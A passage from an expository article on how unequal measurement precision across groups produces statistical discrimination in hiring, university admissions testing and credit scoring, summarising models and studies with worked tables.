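Losses and gains in group B balance only if the employer hires both strong and weak candidates. Aigner and Cain also considered an employer who hires only people with high estimates. In their extreme example, the test is perfect for white workers and worthless for Black workers, and the employer hires only people with above-average estimates. Half of the white workers get jobs, but no Black worker does, because every Black worker gets the average estimate. Aigner and Cain thought this version more relevant to college admissions than to labour markets, where wages can adjust. This version also describes any model that accepts or rejects people, such as one that screens loan applicants.

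The effect of a cutoff depends on whether the employer applies it to raw scores or to estimates. In the table below, an applicant is qualified if their true ability exceeds 1, as it does for 15.9% of each group. False negatives are qualified applicants the employer rejects, and false positives are unqualified applicants it hires.

| Hiring rule | Hired: A | Hired: B | False negatives: A | False negatives: B | False positives: A | False positives: B |
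|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score above 1 | 18.6% | 24.0% | 22% | 32% | 7% | 16% |
| Estimated ability above 1 | 13.2% | 7.9% | 36% | 67% | 4% | 3% |
| Estimated ability above 0.63 | 24.0% | 18.6% | 13% | 41% | 12% | 11% |

Hiring on raw scores favours group B, and hiring on estimates favours group A, because noise spreads the scores out but makes the estimates more alike. The variance of the scores is Var(ability) + Var(noise), which is 1.25 in group A and 2 in group B. The variance of the estimates is reliability × Var(ability), which is 0.8 in group A and 0.5 in group B. A cutoff of 1 is above the average, so more people exceed it in the group with the wider distribution. An applicant needs a score above 1.25 in group A, but above 2 in group B, to get an estimate above 1.

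When the employer hires more than half of the applicants, the cutoff is below the average and both results reverse. With a cutoff of −1, the employer hires 81.4% of group A and 76.0% of group B if it uses raw scores, and 86.8% and 92.1% if it uses estimates. With a cutoff of 0, it hires half of each group under either rule. Emelianov and colleagues cite the general result that an employer who uses estimates under-represents the noisier group when hiring fewer than half of the candidates.

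The table's first two rules fill different numbers of jobs, which makes them hard to compare. If the groups are the same size, a cutoff of 0.63 on the estimates fills as many jobs as a cutoff of 1 on the raw scores. Switching from raw scores to estimates then swaps the two groups' hiring rates but raises the average ability of the people hired only from 1.08 to 1.10. In this example, the choice of rule matters much more to the two groups than to the employer.

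Qualified people in group B do worse than qualified people in group A under every rule in the table. Hiring on raw scores gives group B more jobs, but the employer still rejects 32% of qualified applicants in group B, compared with 22% in group A. Group B's higher hiring rate comes from unqualified applicants who were lucky on the test. Changing the cutoff can equalise hiring rates, but the employer needs more information to get better at identifying the qualified applicants in group B. Averaging four independent tests for each applicant in group B would cut the noise variance to 0.25 and remove the difference between the groups.

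### Discrimination and informative signals

Average pay can also differ when an employer hires everyone but uses the signal to decide who does which job. Chambers and Echenique (2018), in *A Characterization of "Phelpsian" Statistical Discrimination*, give a small example with three types of worker, each making up a third of two groups, here called C and D. The firm has two jobs:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
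|---|---|---|---|
| Output in the first job | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output in the second job | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |

In group C, the signal identifies type 1 workers but can't distinguish type 2 from type 3. This doesn't matter, because both types belong in the second job. In group D, the signal identifies type 3 workers but can't distinguish type 1 from type 2. The firm's best choice is to put both types in the first job, where type 2 workers produce nothing. If the firm pays workers what it expects them to produce, average pay is 1.50 in group C and 1.33 in group D. The gap is exactly the output lost by putting a third of group D in the wrong job.

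Chambers and Echenique then prove more generally that differences of this kind are impossible only if each mix of skills can arise from just one distribution of signals. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Discrimination and Statistical Informativeness*, interpret this condition pessimistically. It means two groups with the same skills never have different signals, so there are no groups to discriminate between. Whenever the signals differ, at least one possible firm will pay the groups differently on average.

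To find out which group loses, Escudé and colleagues use Blackwell's theorem, a result from the 1950s. By this theorem, one source of information is at least as useful as another for every possible decision when it leads to beliefs that are more spread out around the same average. Group A's estimates are more spread out than group B's in this way. If one group's signal is less informative in this sense, no firm pays that group more on average and some firms pay it less. If neither signal is more informative, as with groups C and D, some firms favour one group and some favour the other. A firm with the roles of types 1 and 3 reversed would pay group D more.

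These results concern average pay, and the group with lower average pay can still have the higher hiring rate. Suppose that an employer hires anyone with an estimated ability above −1 and pays them their estimated ability plus 1. It hires 92.1% of group B and 86.8% of group A. But average pay, counting people who aren't hired as earning nothing, is lower in group B, at 1.03 compared with 1.06. The employer has more information about group A, so it can avoid more unproductive hires from that group.

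The same reasoning applies in a version of the model where firms pay to interview a worker and learn their signal. An interview that reveals less is worth less, so some firms interview only the group with the more informative signal, and no firm interviews only the other group. None of this explains why a particular group would have the less informative signal. Onuchic (2023) similarly notes in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* that economic theories of discrimination rarely explain which groups face it.

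### A large résumé audit

In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) use unequal precision to explain the results of a field experiment. In 2016 and 2017, they sent 36,880 applications from fictitious new college graduates to 9,220 job advertisements across the United States, four for each job. They randomly assigned names that suggested race and gender, along with degrees, internships and skills, and recorded which applicants employers called back, for example to arrange an interview.

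About 15% of applications received a callback. The table gives each group's callback rate minus that of white men, in percentage points. Asterisks mark differences that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| | All jobs | Management | Business and finance | Sales | Office and administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | −2.1* | −5.1* | −0.9 | −2.3* | −1.7* |
| Black women | −1.4* | −4.6* | 0.3 | −1.6 | −2.2* |
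| Hispanic men | −0.6 | −4.0* | −1.5* | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Hispanic women | 0.4 | −2.2 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| White women | −0.4 | −3.3* | −0.6 | −0.9 | 0.5 |

The gaps were largest in management. Black men's callback rate there was 28% lower than white men's, so a Black man would need to send about seven applications to get as many callbacks as a white man gets from five. Because the researchers assigned the names at random, the names must have caused the gaps within each type of job. Differences in the size of the gap between types of job are harder to interpret, since management jobs differ from office jobs in many ways.

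Braun and colleagues explain the pattern by how employers judge applicants. Employers can check a certificate or a test result, but they must use their own judgement to assess leadership or creativity from a résumé. In their model, Braun and colleagues assume that these subjective judgements are noisier for minority applicants and that objective information is equally precise for everyone. They were motivated partly by earlier research in which decision-makers in selective labour markets paid less attention to information about minority applicants. The audit doesn't test the assumption, because callbacks alone don't show how close employers' judgements were to the applicants' true abilities.

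Braun and colleagues also assume that employers give subjective impressions the same weight for minority applicants as for others, even though those impressions are noisier. An employer who used all the information optimally would give them less weight for minority applicants, and Braun and colleagues acknowledge that this would weaken or even reverse the model's prediction. To support their assumption, they cite evidence that managers who overruled a job test hired people who left sooner. Yet the employers in the model do adjust for noise in another way, by marking down a good overall assessment when it is noisy. The explanation needs this second adjustment, because employers who made no adjustment at all would resemble the employer who hires on raw scores, and a high cutoff would then favour the noisier group.

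The strongest evidence for the broader explanation comes from the randomly assigned credentials. A sales internship raised callback rates by 1.1 percentage points on average, and programming and data skills together raised them by 1.0. These credentials narrowed the gap between white men and everyone else by 4.1 and 3.7 points respectively in jobs that rely less on subjective judgement, but had almost no effect on the gap in jobs that rely more on it. This fits the idea that checkable information helps only when employers give it enough weight.

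The estimates are imprecise, though. The gap in jobs with less subjective judgement was only about 2 points without the credentials, so the estimates imply that the credentials reversed it, which is impossible under the model. Braun and colleagues attribute the apparent reversal to sampling error. Study abroad also raised callback rates but didn't narrow the gap. After correction for multiple tests, the difference between the two types of job remained statistically significant for the internship but not for the programming and data skills.

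A separate comparison found smaller gaps in occupations whose job advertisements more often mentioned tests, licences or background checks. That pattern depends heavily on a few large occupations and is not statistically significant in a test that accounts for this (p = 0.15).

Prejudice could produce much the same results, because prejudiced employers have more freedom to act on it when a job has no objective criteria. Braun and colleagues don't try to separate prejudice from imprecise information. To measure precision directly, researchers could ask several recruiters to rate the same applicants independently and compare how well the ratings agree within each group. They could also compare the ratings with later job performance, but employers only see the performance of the people they hire.

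### When applicants respond to the test

The models of hiring above a cutoff treat applicants' behaviour as fixed. But people prepare for tests, and how much they prepare may depend on how precise the test is. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (Si and Zhou, 2026) shows that an employer might then prefer applicants from the group with the noisier test.

In the model, applicants know their own ability and can make an effort, such as paying for coaching, that raises their expected score without making them better at the job. Effort is less of a burden for more able people. The employer sees only a noisy score and accepts everyone who scores above some standard. Some unqualified people find it worthwhile to make enough effort to pass.

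A more precise test reduces the number of people who pass or fail by luck, which generally helps the employer. It also makes effort more likely to succeed, so more unqualified people make the effort and pass. When the test is already very precise, luck affects few results and reducing it brings little further gain. The harm from the additional unqualified people who pass then exceeds that gain, so a more precise test leaves the employer worse off.

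Suppose that two groups are equally able and both have very precise tests, but one group's test is slightly noisier. That group has a lower acceptance rate. Yet an employer who can invite only one person to apply, and must choose a group before seeing any scores, will invite someone from the group with the noisier test because its unqualified members are less likely to game the test.

This result holds only under fairly special conditions. Both tests must already be very precise, so the result may not apply to a group whose records are poor. The employer must also be unable to commit to a standard in advance. An employer that could commit would set the standard high enough to deter all unqualified applicants from making the effort, and a more precise test would then always help. Si and Zhou suggest that competition for a fixed number of places can have a similar effect.

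The results also depend on what effort does. Emelianov and colleagues study candidates whose effort makes them better at the job and who compete for a fixed number of places. When the reward for selection is large and effort is equally hard for everyone, candidates in the noisier group work harder on average, and an employer who uses estimates selects a larger share of them. When effort is harder for one group, for example because its members can't afford preparatory courses, that group is under-represented whichever group has the noisier test. Cheaper preparation could then fix the under-representation, even though better tests would not.

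## University admissions tests and disadvantaged applicants

Selective universities face the same problem as employers who hire above a cutoff, but they provide better evidence because they record the grades of the students they admit. American colleges have long used the SAT and ACT, two standardised tests, alongside school grades, recommendation letters and essays. Many stopped requiring a test around the time of the COVID-19 pandemic. Supporters of the change argue that tests shut out disadvantaged applicants, while opponents argue that colleges know too little about those applicants without test scores.

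*Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2026) combines both arguments in one model. In this model, noise alone is not enough reason to drop a test, because the university must then rely on its other information, which may be even noisier for the same people.

### Several measures and a barrier

The model has two groups with the same distribution of ability. The university sees several noisy measures of each applicant, such as grades, letters and a test score, and the noise variance can differ between measures and between groups. A measure can also be biased against a group, for example because referees write weaker letters for its members. The university knows the size of this bias and subtracts it, which it can't do with noise.

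If the noise in each measure is independent, the precisions add up. With P for the sum of a group's precisions, the reliability of the university's combined estimate is:

reliability = P / (P + 1 / Var(ability))

The university, like the employer who hires on estimates, admits fewer than half of the applicants, so the group with the lower combined reliability gets fewer places.

Some people can't apply to universities that require an admissions test because they never take one. Garg and colleagues cite Hyman's finding that for every ten poor students who score well enough for college, another five never take a test but would score well enough if they did.

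Dropping the test brings these people into the applicant pool but removes the test's precision from every applicant's sum. The table below shows that either effect can outweigh the other. The groups are equally large, ability has a variance of 1, and there are places for 20% of the two groups combined. The test has a noise variance of 1 in both groups. The case with weak records uses the settings of a simulation by Garg and colleagues, in which the other information has a noise variance of 1 in group A and 5 in group B. The case with strong records is made up, with variances of 0.25 in group A and 0.5 in group B.

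| | Weak records: B's share of places | Weak records: average ability admitted | Strong records: B's share of places | Strong records: average ability admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test required, everyone can take it | 47% | 1.09 | 48% | 1.25 |
| Test required, a third of group B can't take it | 38% | 1.02 | 39% | 1.16 |
| No test | 34% | 0.80 | 47% | 1.20 |

When a third of group B can't take the test, dropping it makes both outcomes worse if the other records are weak and improves both if they are strong. The best policy in both cases is to keep the test and remove the barrier. Several American states have tried this by making the SAT or ACT compulsory in public schools and paying for it.

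Garg and colleagues prove that, with everything else fixed, dropping the test raises group B's share only if the proportion of the group with access to the test is below a threshold. In the case with weak records, that threshold is about 56%. The average ability of admitted students has a separate threshold for each group, so dropping the test can raise average ability among those admitted from one group and lower it among those admitted from the other.

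If everyone can take the test, dropping it only removes information, and the average ability of the admitted students falls in both groups. Group B's share of places can still rise, but only under this condition:

(reliability for A / reliability for B) without the test < (reliability for A / reliability for B) with the test

The condition can fail even when the test is noisier for group B. Suppose the test's noise variance in the case with weak records is 2 for group B instead of 1. The ratio is then 1.6 with the test and 3.0 without it, so group B loses places when the university drops the test. Even when the condition holds and group B gains places from dropping the test, its most able members' chances of admission fall further behind those of equally able members of group A.

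### Estimates from Texas

To get realistic values for the noise, Garg and colleagues used records of students who enrolled at the University of Texas at Austin between 1992 and 1997. They divided the students by whether their high school was in the more or less economically privileged half, and used college grades after the first year to represent true ability. For each group, they regressed each measure on those grades and converted the leftover scatter into grade points. The table gives the resulting standard deviations of the noise.

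| | More privileged schools | Less privileged schools |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | 3.30 | 3.11 |
| High school class rank | 2.00 | 2.65 |
| First-year college grades | 0.98 | 0.91 |

In this data, the test score is the noisiest measure for both groups, but its precision is about 13% higher for students from less privileged schools than for other students. Class rank, which comes from the school record, is noisier for them, with 43% lower precision.

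The absolute noise estimates are hard to believe, since three grade points would cover most of a four-point scale. Later grades are a noisy measure of ability, and the data include only students who got in. Both problems flatten the slope that Garg and colleagues use for the conversion, which inflates the noise estimates. If the problems are worse in one group, they also distort the comparison between groups. Garg and colleagues report no margins of error, and the small difference for the test could be due to chance.

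Garg and colleagues then simulated 10,000 applicants, half from each group, competing for 1,000 places. Everyone from the more privileged schools takes the test, but only 40% of the others do. In one version, these 40% are a random selection. In the other, applicants weigh the cost of the test against their chances, so the most promising ones take it.

| Information besides the test | Who takes the test in the disadvantaged group | Average grade: with test | Average grade: without | Disadvantaged share: with test | Disadvantaged share: without |
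|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class rank | Random 40% | 3.38 | 3.33 | 24% | 36% |
| Class rank | Most promising 40% | 3.42 | 3.33 | 41% | 36% |
| First-year college grades | Random 40% | 3.66 | 3.74 | 29% | 52% |
| First-year college grades | Most promising 40% | 3.76 | 3.74 | 53% | 52% |

Dropping the test improves both outcomes only when the other information is good and the barrier stops people at random. If the most promising applicants take the test anyway, the university gains little from a larger pool. But that would require applicants to judge their chances correctly, which poorly informed applicants may not do. The 40% figure is also an assumption, based loosely on Californian data about family income and test-taking. More than 99.9% of the applicants in the Texas data had a test score, so that data can't show whom a barrier would exclude.

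A university's best testing policy can also depend on what other universities do. In a version of the model with two universities, some fairly strong applicants skip the test because their second choice will admit them without it. When the test is costly, the preferred university may do best to match its rival's policy on whether to require it.

### Grades at highly selective colleges

*Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 14,620 students who entered several of the most selective American colleges between 2017 and 2023. The "Ivy-Plus" colleges are the eight in the Ivy League plus Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford. The paper regresses first-year college grades on test scores and high-school grades, controlling for family income, race, gender and other characteristics.

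An SAT score of 1600 rather than 1200 predicted college grades about 0.4 points higher. A school average of 4.0 rather than 3.2, which Friedman and colleagues treat as an equally large gap among applicants, predicted a difference of less than 0.1 points. They report that the slope, normalised to put both measures on a common scale, is four times as large for test scores as for school grades.

They also tested whether scores underpredict the grades of disadvantaged students. If the test were biased against these students, they would earn better college grades than other students with the same score. The table gives the difference in grades at a score of 1400, followed by the rise in grades for each extra 100 points. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences in grades.

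| Group | Grades compared with others at the same score | Slope for the group | Slope for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less advantaged high schools | −0.03 | 0.097 | 0.115 |
| Low-income families | −0.04* | 0.089 | 0.109 |
| First generation at college | −0.07* | 0.079 | 0.112 |
| Under-represented minorities | −0.11* | 0.104 | 0.108 |

None of the groups did better than its scores predicted, and most did slightly worse. This is good evidence against the common complaint that the test understates disadvantaged students' preparation, at least among students these colleges admitted.

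It is not evidence that the test is equally precise for everyone. Under the shrinkage rule, members of a group with a lower average tend to do slightly worse than others with the same score, even when the test is equally noisy for both groups.

The slopes are more relevant, because noise flattens them. The slope for first-generation students is 71% of the slope for others, and their shortfall in grades grows from 0.04 points at a score of 1300 to 0.10 at 1500. Noisier scores would produce this pattern, but so would less variation in ability among first-generation students, or their college grades depending less on preparation and more on other factors, such as how many hours they have to work. The published standard errors suggest that chance is unlikely to explain the difference in slope for first-generation students but could easily explain the small difference for minority students.

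### Calibrated scores that differ in precision

Friedman and colleagues describe their result as a lack of "calibration bias", which means bias in the average outcome predicted at each score. Scores can predict that average correctly in two groups and still separate strong from weak applicants much better in one.

Suppose two groups each contain 100 strong and 100 weak applicants. In group A, the test gives half the applicants a 90% chance of being strong and the other half a 10% chance. In group B, the corresponding chances are 60% and 40%. The predictions are calibrated in both groups, but a university that admits everyone with a chance above 50% will admit 90 of the strong applicants in group A and only 60 in group B.

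The university in Garg and colleagues' model has the same problem. In the case with weak records and no test, applicants with an estimated ability of 1 have an average true ability of 1 in both groups, but the standard deviation of their true ability is 0.71 in group A and 0.91 in group B.

To compare precision, researchers need each group's scatter around the predictions, or a statistic that depends on it, such as the correlation between scores and grades. With one predictor, the square of that correlation is R², the share of variance explained. Friedman and colleagues report R² only for all students together. Test scores, along with differences between colleges and years, explain 19% of the variation in first-year grades. Readers can use that figure to judge how useful the test is overall, but not whether it is less useful for some groups.

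### Correlations by group

Marini, Westrick and colleagues (2019) report correlations between SAT scores and first-year college grades by group, for 223,858 students at 171 colleges, in *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT*. They wrote it for the College Board, which runs the SAT and so has an interest in the results. The correlations in the table use the two sections of the SAT together.

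| Group | SAT | School grades |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Asian | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Black | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Hispanic | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Parent with a graduate degree | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Parents without a high school diploma | 0.47 | 0.44 |

SAT scores predict college grades somewhat less well for Black and Hispanic students than for white students, and the gap is larger for high school grades. SAT scores explain 25% of the variation in college grades among white students and 19% among Black students, while high school grades explain 32% and 19%. Under Garg and colleagues' model, these correlations imply that dropping the test would lower Black applicants' share of places if everyone can take it. This result depends on the model's assumptions, including that college grades can stand in for ability.

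A lower correlation doesn't prove that the test is noisier. Marini and colleagues point out that correlations can differ between groups just because one group varies more. First-year grades, the outcome being predicted, had a standard deviation of 0.88 among Black students and 0.78 among white students. If some of that extra variation comes from money problems or a difficult move to college, it is noise in the grades rather than in the test.

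However, Garg and colleagues quote a 2020 report in which a University of California task force said that test scores had more predictive power for under-represented groups.

### What happens when researchers see only admitted students

Colleges have grades only for students who enrolled, which lowers the correlation between test scores and grades without making the test any less precise. Statisticians call this range restriction. If the correlation is 0.5 among all applicants and a university admits the top fifth by test score, the correlation among its students falls to 0.26, because their scores are similar and differences in score explain less of the variation in their grades.

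Range restriction can also create a false difference between groups. If the university admits the top fifth of one group and the top two-fifths of another, the correlations will be 0.26 and 0.31, although the test is equally informative about both.

If a university selects on test scores alone, the slope of college grades on scores stays the same. But universities also reward other strengths, so a student admitted with a low score probably had one of them. If those strengths also raise college grades, the slope among admitted students is too flat. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this problem but note that it would not affect their comparison of groups if it worked the same way in each group. That is a strong assumption when colleges read applications from disadvantaged students differently.

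The correlations in the table from Marini and colleagues are corrected for range restriction using the spread of scores among everyone who took the SAT. Such corrections have not settled whether the test is less informative for minority students. *The Role of Range Restriction and Criterion Contamination in Assessing Differential Validity* (2013) used data on more than 140,000 students and corrected for range restriction and students' choice of courses, since a good grade in an easy course means less. The SAT predicted grades less well for Black and Hispanic students than for white students, and the corrections widened that gap. *Effects of range restriction and criterion contamination on differential validity* (2019) made the same two corrections with data on 363,004 students and found no significant difference between minority and white students in how well the SAT predicted first-year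 performance. A Black–white difference remained in how well it predicted grades over four years.

### Better predictions and similar decisions

A more predictive test does not always change who gets in. In *Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) analysed 13,092 applications to a master's programme in public policy at a competitive American university. Applicants normally submitted scores from the GRE, a graduate admissions test. The outcome was the average grade in the programme's first economics and statistics courses, which was available for most of the 2,159 people who enrolled. For everyone else, the researchers used grades predicted from the full application.

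One study trained models to predict applicants' grades, with and without GRE scores, and simulated admitting the 20% of applicants with the highest predictions. The simpler models used college grades and the strength of the applicant's previous university. The fuller models also used details that language models had extracted from transcripts, letters, CVs and essays.

| | R² without GRE | R² with GRE | Average grade of admitted class without GRE | Average grade with GRE | Decisions that differ |
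|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler models | 18% | 35% | 3.58 | 3.63 | 13.4% |
| Fuller models | 24% | 35% | 3.62 | 3.64 | 9.5% |

In the simpler models, the GRE nearly doubles R² but raises the admitted class's average grade by only 0.05 points. In the fuller ones, the gain is about 0.03 points. Most applicants are clearly above or below the cutoff with either model, and the applicants who change places are close to it and similar to each other. Gaebler and colleagues give a formula for the gain when predictions and grades have bell-shaped distributions:

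gain = standard deviation of grades × increase in correlation × selectivity factor

The correlation is the square root of R², so it rises only from 0.43 to 0.59 in the simpler models. The selectivity factor is 1.4 when a university admits 20% of applicants and 2.1 when it admits 5%, so a test is more useful to the most selective universities.

Range restriction appears in these results too. The simpler model with GRE scores explains 35% of the variation in grades across all applicants but 28% among those who enrolled. The 35% figure depends on the filled-in grades, which could be wrong if rejected applicants differ in ways not recorded in their applications.

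The simulated admitted classes were almost identical in race, gender, nationality and the rank of students' previous universities, whether or not the models used GRE scores. The largest difference was that using the scores admitted slightly more men. This suggests that the test neither harmed nor helped disadvantaged applicants much in this programme, provided that the university uses a statistical model to assess the rest of the application. Admissions officers without such a model may learn less from the other materials. The simulation also leaves out people who didn't apply because of the test, who are central to Garg and colleagues' argument.

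Similar classes don't imply that predictions are equally precise for every group. Gaebler and colleagues' theory of class composition assumes that prediction errors have the same variance in every group, while average grades differ. Under that assumption, more accurate predictions give a larger share of places to the group with the lowest average grades. Perfect predictions would roughly double the share of places going to applicants from the lowest-ranked universities, but this is an increase of only a few percentage points, and using the GRE achieves little of it. To test whether errors are equally large, the researchers could compare predicted and actual grades among enrolled students from high-ranked and low-ranked universities, measuring both the average error and the spread of errors in each group.

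## Credit scores and thin credit files

Mortgage lenders don't see whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid, but those applicants usually have other debts, and their credit records show whether they keep up the payments. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used these records to compare the accuracy of credit scores between groups. They found that scores predict default less well for minority and low-income Americans, and that a better-fitted model would barely narrow the difference in accuracy.

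### From a credit file to a score

American lenders report each customer's accounts, balances and missed payments to credit bureaus, which compile the reports into a file. Scoring companies fit models to past files. The main features are the number of accounts, the length of the history, past defaults, the share of available credit in use, and the mix of account types. The label is whether someone later falls at least 90 days behind on any account, usually within two years. The companies convert the predicted odds into a score, which runs from 300 to 850 for VantageScore, one of the two main brands. The rules bar bureaus from using race, income, address or age.

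A thin file has few accounts or a short history. Blattner and Nelson define the term broadly, to cover anyone with fewer than nine accounts over their lifetime or less than ten years of history. FICO scores a file only if it has an account at least six months old and a recent update.

Even if every entry in a thin file is correct, the file contains too little information to explain why some people default and others don't, so much of the variation remains as outcome noise. Blattner and Nelson use "noise" in a credit score to mean any difference between the score and the person's true risk, including differences caused by missing information.

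### People without a score

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US consumer finance regulator, estimated that 11% of American adults had no credit record in 2010. This was the standard figure for ten years, but the CFPB has now cut it roughly in half. Kambara (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, explains that the original data left out files containing only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts.

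| Share of US adults | 2010, original | 2010, revised | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| Record but no score | 8.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Record with a score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |

The correction mostly moved people from the first row to the second. It lowered the estimated share of adults without a credit score in 2010 from 19% to about 18%. That share then fell to 12.5% by 2020.

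The revision gives no figures by race or income. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) provide some in *Credit Access in the United States*, which links individuals' credit files to their census and tax records. They found that 91% of people have a credit file by age 30, including 94% of Black people and 93% of people whose parents were in the poorest fifth. At 30, Black people had 10 accounts on average and white people had 11. These figures exclude anyone without a Social Security number, including some immigrants. Among people who have a number, there is no important racial difference in who lacks a file.

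### Measuring accuracy when lenders refuse people

Blattner and Nelson linked credit records for 50 million people from 2009 to 2017 to property deeds and a marketing database. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses and combined all minorities into one group. Their low-income group is the poorest quarter of the sample by the credit bureau's income estimates.

Blattner and Nelson counted someone as refused if a mortgage lender checked the person's file and no new mortgage appeared in the next three quarters. By this definition, lenders refused more than half of applicants. As a substitute for mortgage default, the researchers recorded whether each applicant, approved or refused, fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years.

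This substitute is informative but far from perfect. Among approved applicants, 42% of those who fell behind on other debts also fell behind on the mortgage, compared with 4% of the rest. But nearly two-thirds of the people who fell behind on their mortgages had not fallen behind on other debts. If the substitute works less well for one group, the comparison between groups will be wrong.

Blattner and Nelson measured the accuracy of credit scores by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who didn't default had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants, which is 7% lower. It was 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787 for low-income applicants, which is 9% lower. These percentages understate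 the differences because even a useless score has an AUC of 0.5. Measured from 0.5, the scores were 16% less informative for minority applicants and 22% less for low-income applicants.

The best-known figures differ slightly and come from Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021), which reported that scores were about 5% less accurate for minorities and 10% less accurate for the poorest fifth. Both figures come from simulations of Blattner and Nelson's lending model, and the low-income group in their paper is the poorest quarter.

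AUC can also be lower without any extra noise, because people whose true risks are similar are harder to rank, as with range restriction in university admissions. The lending model is meant to separate the effect of noise from the effect of similar risks.

### A badly fitted model or uninformative data

A model trained mostly on white, higher-income borrowers might fit other people badly. If so, training a separate model for each group or giving the smaller group more weight should help. Blattner and Nelson tried both, using 219 features from the files of about 365,000 mortgage applicants. The table lists the AUCs for VantageScore and for models built with XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees.

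| Model | Non-minority | Minority | Gap | Higher income | Low income | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 | 0.830 | 0.744 | 0.086 |
| One model for everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 | 0.891 | 0.814 | 0.077 |
| Separate model for each group | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 | 0.888 | 0.814 | 0.074 |
| One model, groups weighted equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 | 0.888 | 0.812 | 0.076 |

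Training a separate model for each group made almost no difference. The separate models relied on similar features in similar ways, which suggests that a given credit history indicates much the same credit risk in each group. A simple logistic regression with 35 features showed the same pattern, so the complex models probably were not already encoding group membership.

The table does show that a better algorithm can improve predictions for minority borrowers. XGBoost raised their AUC from 0.774 to 0.840, which is higher than VantageScore's AUC for non-minority borrowers, though part of this gain may come from training on the same kind of applicants and the same outcome as the test. But predictions for everyone else improved nearly as much, so most of the gap remained. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) report in *Credit Scores* that their machine-learning model predicts better than a standard credit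 score for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handles poor data better. They may sound more optimistic because a model can improve on the old score for these borrowers without closing the gap between groups.

Blattner and Nelson then compared VantageScore's accuracy across different kinds of credit file. Its AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. It was also 0.72 for people with a past default of 90 days or more, compared with 0.82 for people with no past default. They then sorted applicants into nine types of file by thickness, past default and whether the person had ever had a mortgage. Differences in the mix of files explained 46% of the accuracy gap for minority applicants and 53% for low-income applicants. These percentages are rough because a group's AUC is not the average of the AUCs of its parts.

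Thin files with a serious default made up 24% of minority applicants' files and 11% of non-minority applicants' files. Thin files with no past default were about equally common in the two groups, at 14% and 15%, so thinness alone is not the main difference between them. One default in a short history is hard to interpret because it could be a one-off or part of a pattern.

The other half of the gap remains among people with similar files, and the gap is largest among people who have never defaulted. In thin files without a default, the AUC was 0.827 for non-minority applicants and 0.752 for minority applicants. One possible reason is that the main bureaus do not record some borrowing. Blattner and Nelson tested this by adding records of payday loans, which are small, expensive loans repaid from the next pay packet, but the gap did not narrow.

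Default may also be inherently harder to predict in some groups. Blattner and Nelson mentioned this possibility in the May 2021 version of their paper, and in a revision the following month they treated it as a separate explanation from the model and the data. For instance, minority and low-income workers' earnings are more exposed to recessions, and nobody can predict from a credit file who will lose their job. The direct evidence for this explanation is weak. Blattner and Nelson show that people in these groups with clean files are more likely to start defaulting, but a higher risk is not necessarily harder to predict.

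A better algorithm is therefore unlikely to close the gap. Thicker credit files might close about half of it. The rest might need a new kind of data, or it might be impossible to remove by changing credit scores.

### What equal precision would do

To estimate how much harm the noise does, Blattner and Nelson built a model of a mortgage lender. The lender sees two noisy signals of each applicant's risk, the credit score and a composite of everything else, such as income and the size of the deposit. It combines them using the same shrinkage rule as the employer in the hiring model, and approves anyone whose estimate is above a cutoff.

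The default rate of borrowers who were only just approved shows how much information lenders have. These marginal borrowers would default much more often than the average borrower if lenders' information were good, but no more often if it were useless. Banks don't record who was marginal, so Blattner and Nelson used a law that requires regulators to examine banks' lending in poorer areas. Banks lend more in those areas shortly before an examination, and the extra loans go to people they would otherwise have narrowly refused. If a bank makes ten extra loans and has three extra defaults, the marginal default rate is 30%.

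The estimated rate was 6.9% for marginal minority borrowers, compared with 5.5% for the average minority borrower. For marginal low-income borrowers it was 13.8%, compared with 6.7% for the average low-income borrower. The 13.8% estimate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so results for the low-income group need more caution. Blattner and Nelson combined these rates with approval rates, average scores and the slope of default on scores to estimate how much true risk varies within each group and how noisy the scores are. The last row of the table gives the reliability that these variances imply.

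| | Non-minority | Minority | Higher income | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of true risk | 28.73 | 15.96 | 21.10 | 4.48 |
| Noise variance of the score | 0.50 | 2.46 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Reliability | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The noise in credit scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants, but it is only slightly greater for low-income applicants. Low-income applicants' scores are less reliable mainly because their true risks are so similar to one another. Even with the same noise as higher-income applicants' scores, their reliability would be only 0.93. The data on the occupations of Black men's fathers in the 1973 survey had low reliability for the same reason.

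Blattner and Nelson then simulated what would happen if minority applicants' scores were as precise as everyone else's. In the table, a mistake is a decision the lender would reverse if it knew the applicant's exact risk of default.

| | Non-minority | Minority | Minority, with equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
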